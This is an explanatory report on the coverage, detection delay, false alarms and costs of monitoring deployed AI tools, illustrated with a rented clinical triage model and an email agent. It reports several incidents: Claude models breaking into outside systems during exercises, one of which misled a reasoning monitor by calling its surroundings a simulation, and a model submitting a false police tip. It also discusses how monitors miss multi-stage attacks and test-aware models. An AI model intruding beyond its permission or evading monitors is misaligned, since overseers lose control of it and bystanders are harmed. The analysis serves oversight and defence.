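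Nobody has yet built or run ChainWatch, so it has no detection results. Narayan and colleagues evaluate the design by tracing five published attacks on paper, using feature values they chose as illustrations. They have not estimated the probabilities in A from data, and they say no existing benchmark contains the labelled sequences they would need. Their examples explain the idea but give no evidence of how many attacks it would catch.

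They give no false alarm rate either, and there are reasons to expect many. The model has no state for ordinary work, so it must assign even a harmless call to some stage of an attack. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that R2 could flag legitimate work that spans several services. R3 may also flag legitimate use of the email tool, since an agent that finds a contract in the mailbox and sends it to a client has read private data and then transmitted it. The detector would need the user's request to distinguish this from theft.

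### When the right answer arrives late or never

The detectors described above look mainly for attacks. A monitor of the ranking model also has to find errors that no attack caused, so it must compare the model's choices with the right answers, or ground truth. Anyone can check a converter's answer immediately with simple arithmetic, but a clinic may learn only days later that a low-ranked message described an emergency. Sometimes it never finds out, because the patient goes to another hospital. Rao and colleagues report that a lack of good ground truth is a barrier to monitoring, and they quote a paper that describes the labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

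Judging the model's rankings by patient outcomes can also be misleading. If the model ranks a message highly and a nurse replies within minutes, the patient may recover quickly, and the message will look less urgent than it was. If a patient whose message ranked low turns out to be ill, the illness may have started after they wrote it, so the low ranking may have been correct.

An alternative to waiting for outcomes is to look for changes in the tool's inputs and outputs. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation study of monitoring for clinical AI, reviews methods that compare new images with older ones or track changes in a model's predictions. The clinic could similarly track the length and vocabulary of messages, or how often the model places chest pain near the top.

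The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* explains that a change in the inputs does not necessarily make the answers worse, and it warns against confusing two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different, for example because a new app encourages patients to write shorter messages. In a prevalence shift, the condition becomes more or less common, as during an outbreak. If a supplier mistook a real rise in emergencies for a technical fault and adjusted the model to flag the usual number of cases as urgent, the adjustment would hide the outbreak.

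The review summarises a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals that tested monitoring without outcome labels. The method detected harmful changes in the data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a model that the researchers updated when the method raised an alarm outperformed an unchanged one. This suggests that a hospital can act before it knows every outcome.

The size of the benefit is less clear. The review reports an AUC improvement of 0.44. Since a perfect score is 1, the unchanged model could have scored no more than 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Either the model had become almost useless or the figure is in another unit, such as percentage points. A clinic that rents its model cannot retrain it after an alarm, so the clinic would have to ask the supplier to act or stop relying on the rankings.

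The other approach is to create some of the missing answers. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses a system that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. Nobody would notice its mistakes in routine work, so the article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays it called normal. It also argues that reports of harm are not enough on their own, because staff report few of the problems that occur with medical devices.

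The clinic could do the same with messages near the bottom of the list. A clinician would read a random sample of these messages on the day they arrive, without seeing the model's ranking, and judge how urgent each one is. The sample has to be random because staff who choose which messages to check will tend to pick those that already look worrying. Because the messages are read the same day, the check can also help the patients concerned.

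A cumulative sum chart, another method that *FAMOS* mentions, can show whether mistakes are becoming more common. Suppose reviewers usually find two badly ranked messages in each weekly sample. The clinic keeps a running score

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 2 − 1),

where xₜ is the number found in week t, 2 is the usual number and 1 is an allowance for chance. It investigates when the score exceeds 5. Three weeks with 4, 5 and 6 mistakes give scores of 1, 3 and 6, so the alarm comes in the third week. One week with 4 mistakes followed by a normal one returns the score to zero.

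### Judging alerts and stopping the tool

Someone has to decide whether an alert reflects an attack, a fault or a harmless change in the work. For the ranking model, that person needs clinical knowledge, because a computer technician cannot tell whether a message about a swollen leg belongs at the top. For the email tool, knowing the company's customers and archiving rules is more useful.

A common way to find the cause of a failed task is to look for a single step that would have led to success if it alone had been correct. Wang and colleagues consider this too narrow. It would also miss the blind copy, because no task failed. The person judging that alert instead has to compare the agent's request, the tool's reply and the mail provider's record.

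Often nobody is clearly responsible for monitoring a tool and acting on the results. A participant in NIST's workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* describes the same problem, drawing on interviews with people who work on healthcare AI. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that each monitoring programme have an owner and "stop rules", which set out in advance when staff must take a tool out of use. Without these, it warns, a model may stay in use while its performance declines unnoticed.

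What monitoring can prevent depends on when the detector runs. Zavrak's detector examines a session only after it has ended, so it can't stop a theft during that session, but it can help staff investigate the theft and prevent the next one. A gateway can hold an email until a rule or a person approves it, which matters because nobody can reliably recall a sent email.

The person in charge also has to know how to turn each tool off. Removing the email tool from the agent's list prevents new requests, but the remote server may still have permission to open the mailbox until staff withdraw it at the mail provider. The clinic can stop using the ranking model by showing messages in order of arrival, if its inbox software still allows this and enough clinicians are available to read them promptly.

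## How much a monitor misses, how late it sees, and how often it is wrong

A customer can put all six parts of a monitor in place and still miss most of the harm a tool does. The amount a monitor records is a poor indicator of how much harm it catches.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a tool's harmful behaviour that a monitor would observe and recognise. It is the product of three shares:

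coverage = r × v × d

Here r is the share of the tool's use that the monitor records and examines. Of the harmful behaviour in that use, v is the share that is visible at the recording point, and d is the chance that the detector recognises visible harm. Coverage is low if any of the three is low.

Suppose an office can monitor its email tool either at a gateway or through the mail provider's record of sent messages. The gateway handles every call, while the mail record leaves out a few accounts held with other providers. The percentages below are invented.

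| | Gateway log | Record of sent messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use recorded and examined (r) | 100% | 90% |
| Harm visible there (v) | 20% | 70% |
| Visible harm recognised (d) | 50% | 80% |
| Coverage | 10% | 50% |

The office can log everything at the gateway and still miss nine in ten harmful acts. The mail record contains less information, but the office catches five times as many harmful acts with it because it shows who received each message.

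The formula assumes that harm is equally common in recorded and unrecorded use. If staff use the tool more carelessly through accounts missing from the mail record, the record's true coverage is below 50%.

Records that nobody examines add nothing to r. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts that it believed might involve internet access and found three of the incidents. The fourth had happened in January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Staff found it only in August, while gathering files for the evaluation group METR.

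The share of harm that a monitor can detect depends on the kind of harm. A detector that judges one call at a time may miss an attack made up of calls that each look harmless. Narayan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 21 of 36 documented attacks on AI agents went through four or more stages. Such a detector may still catch some of those 21, since a single stage can contain an obviously harmful call.

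Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have recognised the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as its coding agent would have stopped two of them. A separate monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the incident that Anthropic considered most worrying. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic reports that newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but three known incidents are a very small test.

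A customer can estimate d by staging harmless imitations of the harm, such as adding an unrequested recipient to messages in a test mailbox, and counting how many the detector flags. It is harder to estimate v because that requires some idea of the harm that nobody has seen. For a remote tool, the estimate of v will usually be a judgement based on what the maker could do out of sight.

### How long the first detection takes

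Low coverage also delays the first detection. If a share h of calls is harmful and the monitor's coverage is c, the average number of calls up to the first detection is

1 / (h × c).

Suppose one call in 10,000 is harmful, the customer examines a random 1% of calls, all harm is visible in the record, and the detector recognises 80% of it. Coverage is then 0.01 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.008, and the first detection comes after 1.25 million calls on average. At 10,000 calls a day, that is 125 days. Examining every call raises coverage to 0.8 and cuts the average to 12,500 calls, or 1.25 days.

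The first detection can take much longer than the average of 125 days. The chance that the monitor has still found nothing after t days is about e^(−t/125). Half the time, the first detection comes within 87 days, but one time in twenty it takes more than 375 days.

If a monitor has coverage c, an average of 1/c harmful calls occur up to and including the first one it detects, however busy the tool is. With coverage of 0.008, that is 125 harmful calls. A less busy tool takes longer to reach that number, so its monitor can go a long time without detecting anything and still be no worse than a monitor on a busier tool.

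The clinic's ranking model is a quiet tool. Suppose it handles 100 messages a day and badly underrates an emergency in one message out of 500, or about one every five days. A clinician rereads a random tenth of the low-ranked messages and recognises 90% of the underrated emergencies among them. Coverage is therefore 9%, so the clinic finds its first case after about 11 underrated emergencies, or 56 days, on average.

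Sampling works much better against harm that affects every call. If an update makes an email tool copy every message to a stranger, h is 1, and the 1% sample with 80% recognition catches the harm after 125 calls on average. At 10,000 calls a day, that takes 18 minutes. A small sample is therefore a reasonable defence against a change that affects every call, like the one in postmark-mcp, but a weak one against a rare fault.

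The customer doesn't know h, so these formulas are more useful for comparing monitors than for predicting when one will detect harm. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency among the field's open questions. The formulas suggest that no single frequency will suit every tool, because the delay depends on how common the harm is and how much of it the monitor can catch.

The formula also covers only the time until a detector examines a harmful call. Running the detector once a week adds a delay of up to seven days, and an alert may then wait for someone to read it. The people affected may learn of the harm even later.

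### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on the police site, and the model filled in its form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

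The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to the police, so the practical harm was probably small. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the warning, lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action and describes the cases found so far as having had "minimal real-world impact".

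Much of the 81 days seems to have passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a report by the news site TechCrunch that the company discovered it only after more than two months. Without the exact date of discovery, outsiders can't calculate how long Anthropic took to find the tip and how long it then took to report it.

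The website had a record of the submission the whole time, but the police had no reason to connect it with an AI model. The spam label kept the tip from investigators and did not show where it came from. Because the tip was a single act, it also caused no rise in errors or series of complaints that might have drawn attention to it.

Anthropic was using its own model and had far better access to the model's activity than a customer normally has with a rented one. The case therefore suggests that access alone does not ensure quick detection. But this is one incident, and it became public because the company eventually found it, so it can't show how long such delays usually are.

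Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster monitor, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have stopped the false tip, because the task required the model to use web pages, so internet access was expected. A rule requiring approval before the model submitted any form would have suited this harm better.

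### What silence proves

Months without an alarm from the monitor are stronger evidence that a tool is safe when the tool has had more independent chances to fail.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

When no failures occur in a set of trials, the rule of three approximates the 95% upper bound on the failure rate as three divided by the number of trials. Pandey and colleagues read 140 skills and found no missed threat, so the failure rate could still be as high as 2.1%. If it were higher than that, 140 trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the tool is safe.

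The approximation is inaccurate for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. A detector that caught all three of Anthropic's main incidents could still miss up to 63% of similar ones. Even that figure assumes the three were a random sample of such incidents, which they were not.

To show that fewer than one call in 10,000 is harmful, a customer needs to check about 30,000 calls and find none harmful, even with a detector that never misses. If the detector catches only 80% of harmful calls, the number rises to 37,500, which would take 375 days at 100 calls a day.

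The calls also have to be independent. An agent that repeats the same search 10,000 times tests little beyond that search. And if the harm can't be seen from where the monitor records, as when a remote server secretly copies mail, the monitor will record no harm whether or not the tool is stealing.

When the tool changes, the customer has to start counting again unless there is good reason to think the change was harmless, because earlier calls show only how the old version behaved. Suppose a hosted model changes every 30 days and the customer examines 100 calls a day with a perfect detector. The customer then has at most 3,000 relevant calls at any time, so the upper bound never falls below one in 1,000, even if the record stays clean for several years.

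Triggers create a similar problem. If a skill does harm only outside working hours, no number of clean runs during working hours will reveal the harm. The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Likewise, if the model can detect that probe queries are a test, a thousand clean results may be little evidence of how it will handle the next real request.

### Base rates and false alarms

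When harmful calls are rare, most of a monitor's alerts can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose a tool handles a million calls, of which ten are harmful, and the monitor flags 95% of the harmful calls and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 9.5 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

Bayes' theorem gives the general result. If h is the share of calls that are harmful, d the share of those that the detector recognises and f the share of harmless calls that it flags, then

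P(harmful | alert) = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f).

Here h is the base rate. When h is tiny, the harmless calls so outnumber the harmful ones that f largely determines the answer.

| Harmless calls flagged | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

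If the detector caught all ten harmful calls but still flagged one harmless call in 1,000, the share of flagged calls that were harmful would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows that software that looks for break-ins to computer networks can produce mostly false alarms when break-ins are rare. Its example is a small office whose computers produce a million log records and suffer two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

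The office was hypothetical, and Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so the paper relies on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Axelsson concluded from these studies that most operators would already have lost faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. The same may well be true of people who review alerts about AI tools, and it is probably true of users who face too many approval requests. Reading a thousand alerts to find nine or ten real ones also takes staff time.

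Axelsson also points out that, because intrusions are rare, even a poor detector is almost always right when it raises no alarm. Overall accuracy is therefore a misleading measure of a monitor. The detector in the million-call example classifies 99.9% of calls correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% correctly, because it would be wrong only about the ten harmful calls.

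#### Raising the share of real alerts

One remedy is to apply the detector where harm is more common. Suppose 10,000 of the million calls send mail to an address the office has never used before, and nine of the ten harmful calls are among them. If the detector examines only those 10,000, it raises about 8.6 real alerts and 10 false ones, so 46% of the alerts are real. Coverage falls from 95% to about 86%, because the tenth harmful call is outside the group.

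Anthropic narrowed its search in a similar way after finding the fourth incident. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Those incidents comprised seven runs, or fewer than one per million transcripts reviewed. The flagged transcripts were not all false alarms, since the first stage looked for internet access rather than harm, but a reviewer may have to get through a lot of material when serious incidents are this rare.

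A second, independent signal can help even more. If another detector with the same error rates checks each alert and makes unrelated mistakes, both detectors flag about nine of the ten harmful calls and only one harmless call. But two detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a company's routine archive copies as theft.

Waiting for further signals can let harm continue. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive when most are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" to govern the response. Waiting suits a suspected loss of quality in the unit converter better than a suspected theft of mail, because messages may keep leaking during the wait.

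#### Measured error rates

Published error rates for agent tools are far above 1 in 100,000. *SkillSentry* wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless skills, and the best combination of evidence that Truong-Le and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 8%. Both are checks before use, but monitors of live behaviour also raise many false alarms. Yuan and colleagues' network detector flagged about 90% of harmless cases when it could not decrypt the traffic.

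Even with a 3% false-positive rate, most alerts in a large registry can be false. In a registry of 100,000 skills, about 160 would be malicious if the share were close to the one Liu and colleagues confirmed. A scanner that caught 95% of the malicious skills and flagged 3% of the harmless ones would raise about 3,150 alerts, of which only 152 (5%) would be real. If many malicious skills went unconfirmed in that study, a larger share of the alerts would be real.

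Most tests are also too small to show that a detector is good enough. The rule of three applies to false alarms as well, so showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. *VIPER-MCP* raised none on 130 servers, which is compatible with a rate of up to 2.3%. Zavrak's test of detectors for agent sessions included 605 harmless sessions, so even a detector that flagged none of them could have a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

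The mix of cases in a test can make a detector look even better than it is. About 86% of Zavrak's sessions contained attacks, so a detector that flagged every session would have been right about 86% of the time. The same detector would be wrong almost every time in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. Zavrak mainly reports the AUC, which does not depend on this mix, but customers can't tell from the AUC how many false alarms to expect at a particular threshold. They can find out by running the detector on a few weeks of their own traffic before relying on it, and counting the alerts that turn out to be harmless.

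Missed attacks are harder to measure because an attacker who knows about a monitor can adapt to it. A detection rate based on past attacks may therefore overstate how many new ones the monitor will catch.

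## What monitoring costs

A monitor costs something to set up, something each time it examines a call, and something each time a person deals with an alert. Over a given period, the total is

C = S + cN + aA.

Set-up and routine upkeep cost S, which is much the same for a busy tool as for a quiet one. Examining N calls costs cN, where c is the cost per call, and this total rises with use. Handling A alerts costs aA, where a is the cost per alert. When harm is rare, aA depends mainly on the false alarm rate.

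There seems to be no published figure for the monetary cost of setting up a monitor for a bought AI tool. The nearest evidence comes from a Korean hospital that built a daily screening system for errors in diagnosis codes. According to *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System*, one employee led the work for about six months in 2025 alongside routine duties. The hospital hired nobody and bought nothing, so its accounts show no extra spending, although the employee's time was a cost. Scientific American reported that Stanford needed 115 staff hours over eight to ten months to audit two models for fairness and reliability. That was a one-off audit, but a monitor needs a similar baseline to detect a decline.

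Probes are cheap to run, with the least expensive methods costing under $3 a year for hourly tests. Screening every real call costs more.

### Screening every exchange with a classifier

The best evidence on cost per call comes from Anthropic, which uses classifiers to stop its models helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These classifiers screen for misuse by users rather than misbehaviour by a tool, but a customer who checked every call to a tool would need similar computation.

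Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported that an early version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 version adds only about 1% to computing, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the steps between the two:

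| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Ordinary requests refused | Serious gaps found per million attack attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older system, with separate checks of questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier first, costly one second | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Check of the model's internal activity first, costly classifier second | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

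The check in the last row, called a linear probe, costs almost nothing because it applies a simple formula to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. It is unrelated to probe queries.

The two reported overheads are roughly consistent, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's 1%. They are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic's figure is for Claude Opus 4, whereas the trial on live traffic used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage overhead when it monitors a larger model.

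The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the older system in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one. The final system's low rate of serious gaps is based on a single gap in about 198,000 attempts.

Customers of a hosted model can't use the method that needs the least computing, because only the company that runs the model can read its internal activity. The third row is more relevant to them because both of its classifiers need only the text. By the same arithmetic, that system would increase computing by about 6.6% if the customer's classifiers were as efficient as Anthropic's.

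### A cheap filter before a costly one

Two-stage screening saves money because most calls never reach the expensive stage. If the first filter costs c₁ per call, the second costs c₂ and the first sends on a share e of calls, the average cost is

c = c₁ + e × c₂.

If a classifier costs 0.3 cents per call, running it on a million calls costs $3,000. A first filter at a third of that price costs $1,000 for the same calls. If the filter sends 10% of them on to the classifier, that second stage adds $300, for a total of $1,300. The prices are invented, but the proportions are those of Cunningham and colleagues' first two-stage system.

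The first filter now accounts for 77% of the bill, so the next saving has to come from there. If the first check is almost free and passes 5.5% of calls on for further checking, as in the final system, the total falls to about $165, roughly an eighth of $1,300. This matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The first two-stage system cut costs by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier it replaced. A newer classifier and more efficient software accounted for a factor of three, and the filter accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

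A first filter also adds a chance to miss harmful calls. If it passes on 95% of them and the second stage recognises 95% of those, the pair catches about 90%. Customers can reduce these misses by passing on more of the uncertain cases, at a higher cost. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that, across several kinds of harmful text, passing on more cases made almost no difference to accuracy except for toxic language, where most samples went to the slowest stage and the delay rose from 59 to 75 milliseconds. A customer should therefore test whether passing on more cases helps with its own traffic before paying for it.

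### Delay and storage at a gateway

A monitor that can block a call has to examine it first, so the agent waits. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) measured this wait at four places in Shaw's own control system. The median decision took 39.5 milliseconds inside the agent's own program, 43.9 in a hook (a check that a coding agent runs before each tool call), 54.7 at a web proxy and 91.8 at an MCP gateway.

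These figures come from one laptop, so they are a rough guide. An agent that made 50 calls in a row through the gateway would wait 4.6 seconds in all. Users may not notice, because a model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond, according to *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026).

Other measurements are lower. *Cartograph* (2026) reports that a gateway added 5 milliseconds, or 0.8% of the time for a direct call. But each call also started a new program and opened a new connection, which took about 650 milliseconds. If the connection had stayed open, 5 milliseconds would have been a much larger share of the total time.

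Storage can be a bigger problem than delay. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes a control layer that added about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy. After 1,000 small tasks, it held 10,003 audit entries and had used an extra 7.7 megabytes of memory. At that rate, a million tasks would produce ten million entries and fill nearly 8 gigabytes, so someone has to decide which entries to keep and for how long.

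A gateway can also change how much text the agent's model has to read, and so how much the customer pays the model's provider. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways with up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. Some gateways show the model every tool's description in each interaction, so the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of tools. Others let the agent search for the tools it needs, which keeps the amount roughly constant. The added cost comes from connecting many tools rather than from monitoring them, but a company that puts all its tools behind one gateway to monitor them may have to pay it.

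### Staff time

The monitor in the earlier million-call example raised about 1,010 alerts, of which 1,000 were false. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 84 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work.

Nobody seems to have published the cost of handling an alert about an AI tool, so an estimate has to come from another field. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* estimates what clinics spend on heart monitor alerts that turn out to need no action. A clinic with 600 patients who have implanted monitors receives 5,078 of these alerts a year on average, and staff spend 956 hours on them at a cost of $50,399. That works out to about 11 minutes and $10 per alert, at about $53 an hour.

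At $53 an hour, the 84 hours would cost about $4,400. If each alert took 11 minutes, as in the heart clinics, the cost would be about $10,000. The five-minute estimate is plausible for simple cases. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* cites data showing that 52% of alerts about cancer patients' symptoms took under five minutes and another 36% took between five and ten. Staff at the Korean hospital estimated that most flagged cases took one minute, but that cases took 10 to 20 minutes when they had to read the whole medical record.

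In this example, human review costs more than computing. At the invented prices, two-stage screening of the million calls costs $1,300 and reviewing the alerts costs $4,400. Reducing false alarms from one in 1,000 harmless calls to one in 10,000 would save about $4,000, three times the cost of screening.

The average cost per alert is also misleading because staff can close a false alarm in minutes, while a real one may take weeks. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, describe such a case at UW Health, a US health system that uses AI to draft notes of patients' visits. After a change to a template, the accuracy of diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35%. UW Health's monitoring, which included dashboards and a weekly review, detected the fall. Staff then had to redesign the template, retrain some users and change how they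 introduced new users to the tool.

Wang and Wang reviewed reports on 12 hospital AI deployments, along with broader studies of monitoring, and found no cost estimate that another hospital could reuse. They cite an earlier review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 28% reported implementation costs and 57% reported operating costs. Most of the evidence shows which tasks people do, such as checking drafts or updating data, but not how long the tasks take.

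Even detailed accounts of monitoring tend to leave out its cost. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 of its own radiology algorithms, which run more than 10,000 times a week. Software emails technical staff about failures every day, the team examines trends every week, and each algorithm has a yearly review. The weekly check revealed that two algorithms had stopped receiving any images. Cook and colleagues do not report what this work costs, but they do report that when an algorithm that outlines blood vessels failed, specialists had to do the job by hand and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

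Checking whether a medical AI tool's answers are right can be especially expensive. *FLARE* (2026) reports a cost of 25.49 Canadian dollars per case for evaluating one tool on 344 cases. About 84% of that pays for a radiologist, who spends 22 minutes labelling each case and 7 minutes reviewing the result. A clinician can judge the urgency of a patient's message much faster, but the clinic will still pay mainly for clinical time. Partly because labelling is so expensive, Dolin, Li and colleagues argue for statistical tests that need few labelled cases (*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, 2025).

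### How many organisations pay for it

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of US hospitals. Of those that used predictive AI in 2024, 79% said they evaluated or monitored it after putting it to use, 18% did not know, and the remaining 3% or so said they did not. Only 58% evaluated or monitored all or most of their models.

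These answers probably overstate how much hospitals monitor continuously, since a hospital that evaluated a model only once after launch could also answer yes. The 18% are worrying for a different reason, because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. The comparison by size covers local testing for accuracy and bias, which medium and large hospitals were more likely to do than small ones.

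Monitoring appears to be less common outside hospitals. TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the publisher Gradient Flow in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small companies, monitored their AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Set-up time may explain part of that gap. A monitor that takes 200 hours to set up requires less than a second of staff time per call in the first year at a company that makes a million calls a year, but 72 seconds at one that makes 10,000.

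Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a plan for surveillance after deployment in only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

Participants in NIST's workshops gave several reasons for the lack of monitoring. Rao and colleagues report complaints about the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring". Long agent tasks and human review were particular concerns. Participants also had trouble hiring qualified experts and training existing staff. One warned that an organisation without enough experts could develop "blind spots and overconfidence" because it would not know what to watch.

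Some of the obstacles came from incentives. Vendors need customers willing to pay extra for monitoring, while competition rewards companies for releasing products quickly. Internal procedures can also cause delays, and one participant described waiting months for permission to begin a study. These views come from people who chose to attend a workshop, so they help explain the survey results but do not show how common each obstacle is.

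### Costs that do not appear on an invoice

A useful log often contains the private data that the customer most wants to protect. If the clinic records every message it sends to the ranking model, it creates a second copy of its patients' complaints, which it has to secure and eventually delete. Removing names only partly protects patients' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of an agent's activity can reveal who was using it.

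Many customers will buy the monitor from another company, which then needs access too. *Aival Monitor, Aival Analysis Lab*, from a company that sells a monitor for radiology AI, lists as a limitation that customers have to send the company the AI product's results. A monitor that compares an email tool's requests with the messages actually sent has to read the outgoing mail, and a network detector may need to decrypt traffic. A gateway may also hold the passwords for every tool behind it. An attacker who took over such a monitor could learn more than one who took over any single tool. The customer therefore has to check the monitor before approving it, pin its version and limit its access, as it would for the tool being monitored.

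**Alert fatigue.** Reviewers catch fewer problems in the same 84 hours if they stop reading carefully. If they dismiss half of the real alerts along with the false ones, coverage falls by half while the wage bill stays the same. Asking users to report problems can fail in a similar way. One participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore automated surveys unless they were unhappy.

**Blocked work.** If the monitor in the million-call example blocks calls instead of only reporting them, its false alarms stop 1,000 legitimate ones. If an employee loses ten minutes to each of these by waiting, explaining and trying again, that adds 167 hours, about twice the time that reviewers spend on the alerts. These hours are spread across the office, so nobody is likely to attribute them to monitoring.

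The monitor can also fail. A customer can set it to fail closed, which stops calls when no decision is available, or to fail open, which lets them through. Shaw found that the hook for coding agents never requested a decision from the control system when a call contained a whole number of about nine quadrillion or more. The hook then blocked the call if set to fail closed, even when the policy allowed it, and did not stop the call if set to fail open, even when the policy prohibited it. A tool that uses very long identification numbers could trigger this fault during ordinary work.

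### Who pays, and how often they pay for the same work

A maker that screens its own model can spread the cost across all its customers through the price, whereas customers who do the monitoring must each pay for their own set-up and reviewers. Within a customer's organisation, the people who do the work may not have chosen the tool. Wang and Wang describe a government hospital in Southeast Asia where staff in each department had to keep a new chatbot's information up to date in addition to their existing jobs. The people whom a tool might harm, such as the clinic's patients, pay nothing for monitoring but suffer if the clinic economises on it.

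Many customers are monitoring the same products. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025. Of these, 88% used tools from third-party developers and 75% used tools from the company that supplied their records system. Hospitals that reported any uses averaged more than nine, so a hospital that monitors each use separately may also duplicate its own work. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends monitoring abilities that several uses share, such as summarising, instead of starting again for each task.

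Suppose 200 clinics rent the same ranking model, and each spends 100 hours a year monitoring it. Each clinic spends 70 of those hours on questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as whether the provider has changed the model, and the other 30 on how the model handles its own patients. Together the clinics spend 20,000 hours a year, of which nearly 14,000 repeat work that one team could do for all of them.

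Organisations that monitor separately also waste evidence, because each learns only from its own cases. In the earlier example, a clinic took 56 days on average to find its first badly underrated emergency. If 200 such clinics were monitoring, one of them would find a case after about seven hours on average. The other 199 would benefit only if that clinic told them, and participants in NIST's workshops said organisations have little incentive to report incidents.

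## Setting the depth of monitoring by what the tool does

Suppose an office uses 30 AI tools and has ten hours of staff time a week to monitor them. If it divides the time equally, each tool gets 20 minutes, enough to review four alerts at five minutes each, and the email tool gets no more attention than the unit converter. The office could instead vary the depth of monitoring, meaning how much of a tool's behaviour it observes, how often, and whether it responds before or after the behaviour takes effect.

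### The argument for proportion

The case for varying the depth has three premises:

1. Monitoring uses money and staff attention, and few organisations have enough of either to watch every tool closely.
2. The harm a tool can do depends on its function and its authority.
3. An error does less harm when someone or something reliably catches it before it takes effect.

If these assumptions are true, an hour of monitoring prevents more harm when the customer spends it on tools that could do serious damage before anyone noticed. The customer should monitor a tool more deeply when its function and authority allow it to do more harm, and less deeply when a reliable check follows its work. This also assumes that monitoring can detect the harm.

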